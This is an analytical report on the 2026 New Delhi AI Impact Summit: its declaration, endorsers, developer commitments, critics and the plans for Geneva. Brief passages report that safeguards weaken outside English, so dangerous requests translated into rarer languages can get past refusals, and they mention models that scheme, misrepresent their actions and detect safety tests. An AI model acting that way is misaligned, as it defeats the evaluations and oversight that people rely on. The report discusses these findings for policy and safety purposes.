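The number of endorsers kept changing because countries joined after the summit:

- On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, or 88 in all, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
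- Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number on the list in Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).
- Costa Rica and Guatemala had made it 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- Colombia made it 92 by early March.

The latest list therefore has 90 countries. Some accounts, including one of the Carnegie India essays, give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

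The declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that the US, the UK, China and India all endorsed. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed it too. Singh credited the long consultations, which he said gave countries a sense of ownership. The breadth of support is good evidence that a summit on access can win wide consent, although a text that requires so little is also easier to endorse. Only about a quarter as many countries backed each specific initiative. The EU endorsed the declaration but, according to DGA Group, held back from some initiatives because it thought they duplicated work at the UN. Support in Africa was also limited. Twelve of the continent's 54 countries endorsed the declaration. Nigeria, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and South Africa, which joined India's Global South roundtable in 2024, did not.

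### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Thirteen AI developers made separate voluntary promises, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. The Asia Group names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. Singh also mentioned the Indian IT company TCS. Unlike the original group in Seoul, this one included Indian companies, but none of the twelve named here is Chinese.

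Under the commitment on usage data, companies are to study how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The findings are meant to give policymakers evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Singh had told Transformer that he wanted companies to share such data with governments, which could then plan retraining. Publishing the data, rather than sharing it privately, gives small countries with little bargaining power the same information as large ones. Anthropic was already publishing data of this kind before the summit, so the commitment may change little for it.

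The commitment on languages concerns evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Companies agreed to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. They can choose their own tools and methods. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7.

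Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that translating English tests is not enough. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test may leave out questions that Indian patients ask. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They call the commitment a "massive step forward", but want independent researchers to run tests and companies to publish their results.

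At the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The most substantial follow-up since then is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It cites the New Delhi commitments and applies them to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Safeguards can weaken outside English, so someone could translate a dangerous request into a less common language and get an answer that the model would refuse to give in English.

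The brief cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, was consistently the weakest area, especially in languages other than English. This is some of the best evidence for India's framing, because it means testing models in more languages also helps control the severe risks that concerned the governments at Bletchley. The Forum recommends full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum standard of safety for the rest. The brief does not report new test results from the companies that signed in New Delhi.

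## The objections, and what the record shows

Critics of the AI Impact Summit fall into two groups that want nearly opposite things. Some think the summits should have stayed focused on frontier AI, where a few governments and companies could reach specific agreements. Others accept inclusion as an aim, but think India used the word to attract investment and prestige while leaving most people out of the decisions.

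### The loss of focus on frontier AI

Transformer argued for a narrower summit the week before the event opened. The Bletchley and Seoul summits brought together a fairly small group and produced safety promises from companies and a declaration on risks including loss of control. It said the UN and other bodies already work on wider access to AI, so a summit on access repeats their work and neglects frontier AI. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which runs discussions on international governance, told Transformer he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would look at the seven chakras and recommend pushing one or perhaps two.

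Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) took a similar view after the summit, writing that governments in New Delhi treated AI more as an economic asset to win than as a hazard to contain. She did not blame India alone, since the focus had already widened beyond frontier developers at the Seoul summit and spending plans had been prominent at the Paris summit. She objected that the playbooks and guiding principles in the 2026 Delhi declaration create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

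Transformer expected no commitments like those made in Seoul, where sixteen companies had agreed to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. It was largely right. Thirteen developers made promises in New Delhi, but these were about usage data and languages.

The Seoul promises seem to have had some effect. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). But the promises were vague. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment and attended all four summits, told Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India in the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026) that they were a good start. He said they left open which tests companies would run, how far outsiders would be involved and what companies would report to whom. Governments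 had also dropped their plan for severe-risk thresholds by the Paris summit, a year before India's. India therefore had less to give up than the critics suggest.

### Prestige, investment and who had a say

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, anticipated much of the other criticism in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* (2025), published less than a month after Modi's announcement in Paris. Sinha argued that Modi's government treats chairing international forums as a prestige project. The government had promoted its digital public infrastructure so heavily during India's G20 presidency that Sinha compared the coverage to hagiography. Sinha also expected a summit on innovation, investment and access to help the government avoid scrutiny of its weak protection of rights, including its lax approach to AI in health care and facial recognition.

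Sinha was right about investment, but the prediction about scrutiny is harder to judge. The 2026 Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, although the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all do. India may have preferred the omission, but Russia and Iran also endorsed the declaration and were unlikely to want a passage on rights.

Sinha also saw an opportunity for India to draw attention to languages that AI serves badly and to build on the support open-source AI had received in Paris. The companies addressed languages in their commitments. The declaration mentioned open-source AI once, with the qualification "where appropriate".

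*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that companies dominated the summit and that the "optics of inclusion" hid how selective it was. It draws on the experience of Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who welcomed the fact that this summit, unlike earlier ones in the series, was not invitation-only. But she said the main discussions left out civil society organisations on the day the technology chief executives attended. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel, on which Nelson spoke, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

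Some of this evidence is anecdotal, and one badly placed panel is weak evidence about a summit with hundreds of sessions. The complaint about the executives' day matters more, because that was when civil society could have challenged the companies directly. Alanoca and Okolo give the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who played down AI's energy use by pointing out that training a human takes a lot of energy too.

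They also warn that companies can turn "AI sovereignty" into a sales pitch when governments build on proprietary systems they cannot audit. The American delegation's message in New Delhi gives this some support. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how the US promoted a programme to help partner countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. A country that did this could keep its sensitive data at home but would still depend on American suppliers.

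In India's defence, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said the organisers had opened the doors deliberately, to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, though. The working groups are better evidence. According to the Sunil Abraham Project's reference page on the summit, developing countries other than India co-chaired five of the seven:

- the Philippines and Rwanda on human capital;
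- Nigeria on inclusion, with Switzerland;
- Brazil on safe and trusted AI, with Japan;
- Egypt and Kenya on AI resources;
- Indonesia on economic development, with the Netherlands.

These countries could help shape proposals as well as sign a finished text. But the declaration mostly "takes note" of what the groups produced, and Nigeria had not endorsed the declaration by early March.

Alanoca and Okolo regret the move away from governance, as does Transformer, but no single meeting could satisfy them both. Alanoca and Okolo would open the main discussions to more people, while Transformer would limit talks on frontier AI to fewer countries.

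### Safety in the declarations

The word "safety" does not appear in the 2026 Delhi declaration. The table counts three groups of words in the main text from each summit, leaving out titles, headings and signatories. It also includes the 2024 GPAI declaration, which ministers adopted in New Delhi, though it is not part of the summit series. The figures in brackets are uses per 1,000 words.

| Text | Approximate length | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" or "risks" | "Inclusive" |
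|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 words | 15 (13) | 18 (16) | 6 (5) |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 680 words | 12 (18) | 4 (6) | 2 (3) |
| 2024 GPAI declaration, July 2024 | 790 words | 6 (8) | 3 (4) | 3 (4) |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 800 words | 6 (8) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) |
| 2026 Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 890 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "risk" became much rarer after Bletchley, but the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) used "safe" and "safety" more often relative to its length than the Bletchley text did. "Inclusive" was about as common in the Paris text as in the Bletchley text, so it did not replace the language of safety.

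In New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI ministers acknowledged risks from "particularly advanced AI systems", including malicious use. Nineteen months later, a much larger group of governments endorsed a second New Delhi text that left such risks out. India hosted both meetings, so the choice of host cannot by itself explain the difference.

A table on the Sunil Abraham Project's page shows a much steeper fall. It counts 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. The Bletchley Declaration contains only 15, so the table seems to pool several documents for each of the first two summits but use single texts for the later two. It also counts no words beginning with "open" in the 2026 Delhi declaration, which contains "open-source". Safety language did decline, but by less than the table shows.

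A text can address safety without using the word, and the declaration does have a passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". One sentence in it closely resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. In the version published by the UK government, the governments at Bletchley wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In the version from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the later sentence reads "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". Security can also mean protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas the Bletchley text was about harm that the system itself might cause or help someone cause.

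The working group on this subject, which met in Chennai in December 2025, was called "Safe and Trusted AI". By 10 February 2026, the heading was already "Secure and Trusted AI" in a draft of the declaration, marked "revised", that the Council of the EU circulated to member states. That draft differs from the final text only in small points of language and in its blank list of endorsers, so negotiators had settled the wording at least nine days before the leaders met.

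It is not clear who wanted the change, or whether an earlier draft had "safe" in the heading. The US and British governments had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes by then, so it would be unsurprising if one of them preferred "secure", but there is no direct evidence that either asked for it.

The organisers can point to work on safety outside the declaration's wording. According to Transformer, the working group planned to produce the Trusted AI Commons and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration includes the Commons but not the framework, unless the framework became the voluntary guidance note that accompanies the Commons. The shared tests in the Commons would help countries that cannot develop their own, but developers are not obliged to use them.

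The *International AI Safety Report* is a stronger reply. The governments at Bletchley commissioned this series of scientific assessments, and Bengio presented the second full edition in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes India, China, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the US. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, so its scope is narrower than the first edition's, even though the summit had become broader.

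Vaishnaw wrote one of the report's forewords, in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This language was much closer to the Seoul Ministerial Statement than anything in the declaration he announced later that month. India supported the report and gave it a platform, but it was not a product of the summit. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provided its secretariat, and the declaration does not mention the report.

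The new research network on AI safety in the Global South came from outside government. Rachel Adams's partners in the network included Digital Futures Lab, whose founder, Urvashi Aneja, had spoken at the Global IndiaAI Summit in 2024. Alanoca and Okolo see a wider pattern, in which people who work on AI safety and ethics increasingly meet at events around the official summits.

Cuéllar rejects the charge of dilution. He considers the New Delhi discussions of crop yields, public services and jobs a necessary part of a safety agenda that the rest of the world can join. Carnegie's Indian centre helped to build one of the summit's main initiatives, so he is not a neutral judge. He also thinks people still do not take loss of control seriously enough, and points to early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing. His argument is a good reason to add subjects to the summits,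 but it does not explain why the declaration had to leave out the risks.

### What governments gave up for wide endorsement

Bologa thinks the 2026 Delhi declaration attracted so many endorsers because it required so little of them. A comparison with the Paris statement, which the US and the UK refused to sign, mostly supports her. The version of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada uses the word "governance" five times, backs the UN's work on AI and warns against market concentration. The Delhi declaration takes neither position, never uses the word "governance" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

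The omission of international governance probably mattered to Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* suggests that the US endorsement may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That is possible, but the Paris statement, which the US did not accept, was also non-binding. The removal of international governance better explains why the US accepted the later text.

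Britain's position is harder to explain. It had complained that the Paris statement offered too little on global governance and national security, but it then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had less on governance and only a general passage on security. Either its priorities had changed or its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris were incomplete.

Wide endorsement required few concessions on frontier AI, because the Paris statement had already dropped the specific plans from Seoul. The greater concession was losing the language on rights, competition and the UN, which matters more to critics like Alanoca and Okolo than to those who want a summit on frontier risks.

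Before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) had proposed avoiding this trade-off by splitting the summits into two tracks. The policy memo has 30 authors, including Bengio and Miailhe.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | How advanced AI can serve the public interest |
| Participants | Leading AI countries, with major AI companies possibly as observers | A wider group of countries |
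| Agenda | Set by the Track 1 countries | Set by the host |
| Joint declarations | Main focus of political effort | Other results possible |

Countries would qualify for Track 1 through their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation, or through authority over leading developers. These countries would also choose the hosts two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would work together, with a small permanent team to track past promises. Officials would also meet between the annual summits.

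The argument for Track 1 is that a small group can reach agreements more easily, and that no other forum focuses on the most capable systems. Lucia Velasco, one of the lead authors, put it more bluntly to Transformer, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development.

The memo suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: the EU and 15 countries, including the US, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. India would therefore have a place in talks on frontier AI, whereas at Bletchley it missed the smaller meeting on testing. But no country from Africa or Latin America is on the list, and only Track 1 members could host. Kenya or Brazil could discuss the benefits of AI but would have no formal say over its most serious dangers, although the leaders in Seoul had recognised that "all states will be affected" by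 both.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide which countries lead in AI, that a restricted group may look exclusive, and that the split could create artificial divisions between subjects. Despite these drawbacks, the proposal is more practical than asking about 90 governments to agree on thresholds for dangerous models. Its biggest obstacle is that Track 1 could achieve little without the US, which has shown no interest in international rules since Trump returned to office.

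### Whether the danger had receded

Abhishek Singh's remark that "the worst has not come true" is accurate if "the worst" means a catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that the danger had receded. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

Developers had disclosed reasons for concern before the summit. Several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Companies also reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI issued further warnings about their newest models in early February 2026.

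Bengio and colleagues also found that safety testing before release had become less reliable because models more often detect tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release, so two quiet years are less reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about weaker safeguards in languages other than English came in July, after the summit.

The risks from frontier AI were growing, and the same experts also found strong evidence for India's concern about access. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

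### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He said that AI governance must be "operational" and that Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation by everyone, including developing countries, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses.

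Rösti was speaking at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. That forum strengthens Transformer's argument that a broad summit duplicates the UN's work. The Geneva summit will have to offer something the UN meeting does not.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government set out its plans in more detail on 12 August. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), its two priorities are using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will be in charge of carrying out these aims. The government expects the summit to cost almost six million francs and says sponsors must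 have no influence.

That rule partly addresses the complaint about corporate influence. Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to help plan the agenda. They call for dates that suit people from different regions, and support for people who would struggle to get a visa or pay for a stay in Geneva.

India's emphasis on access looks likely to continue. On a visit to New Delhi in the autumn, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for Geneva and supported equitable access to AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The announced priorities give responsible development and innovation equal weight, but they do not mention frontier AI or severe risks.

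The UAE is expected to host the summit in 2028, though Bologa calls it the "partner" for that year, which leaves some doubt about whether it will host alone. She expects the countries that make concrete offers, such as computing power, training and finance, to set the agenda.
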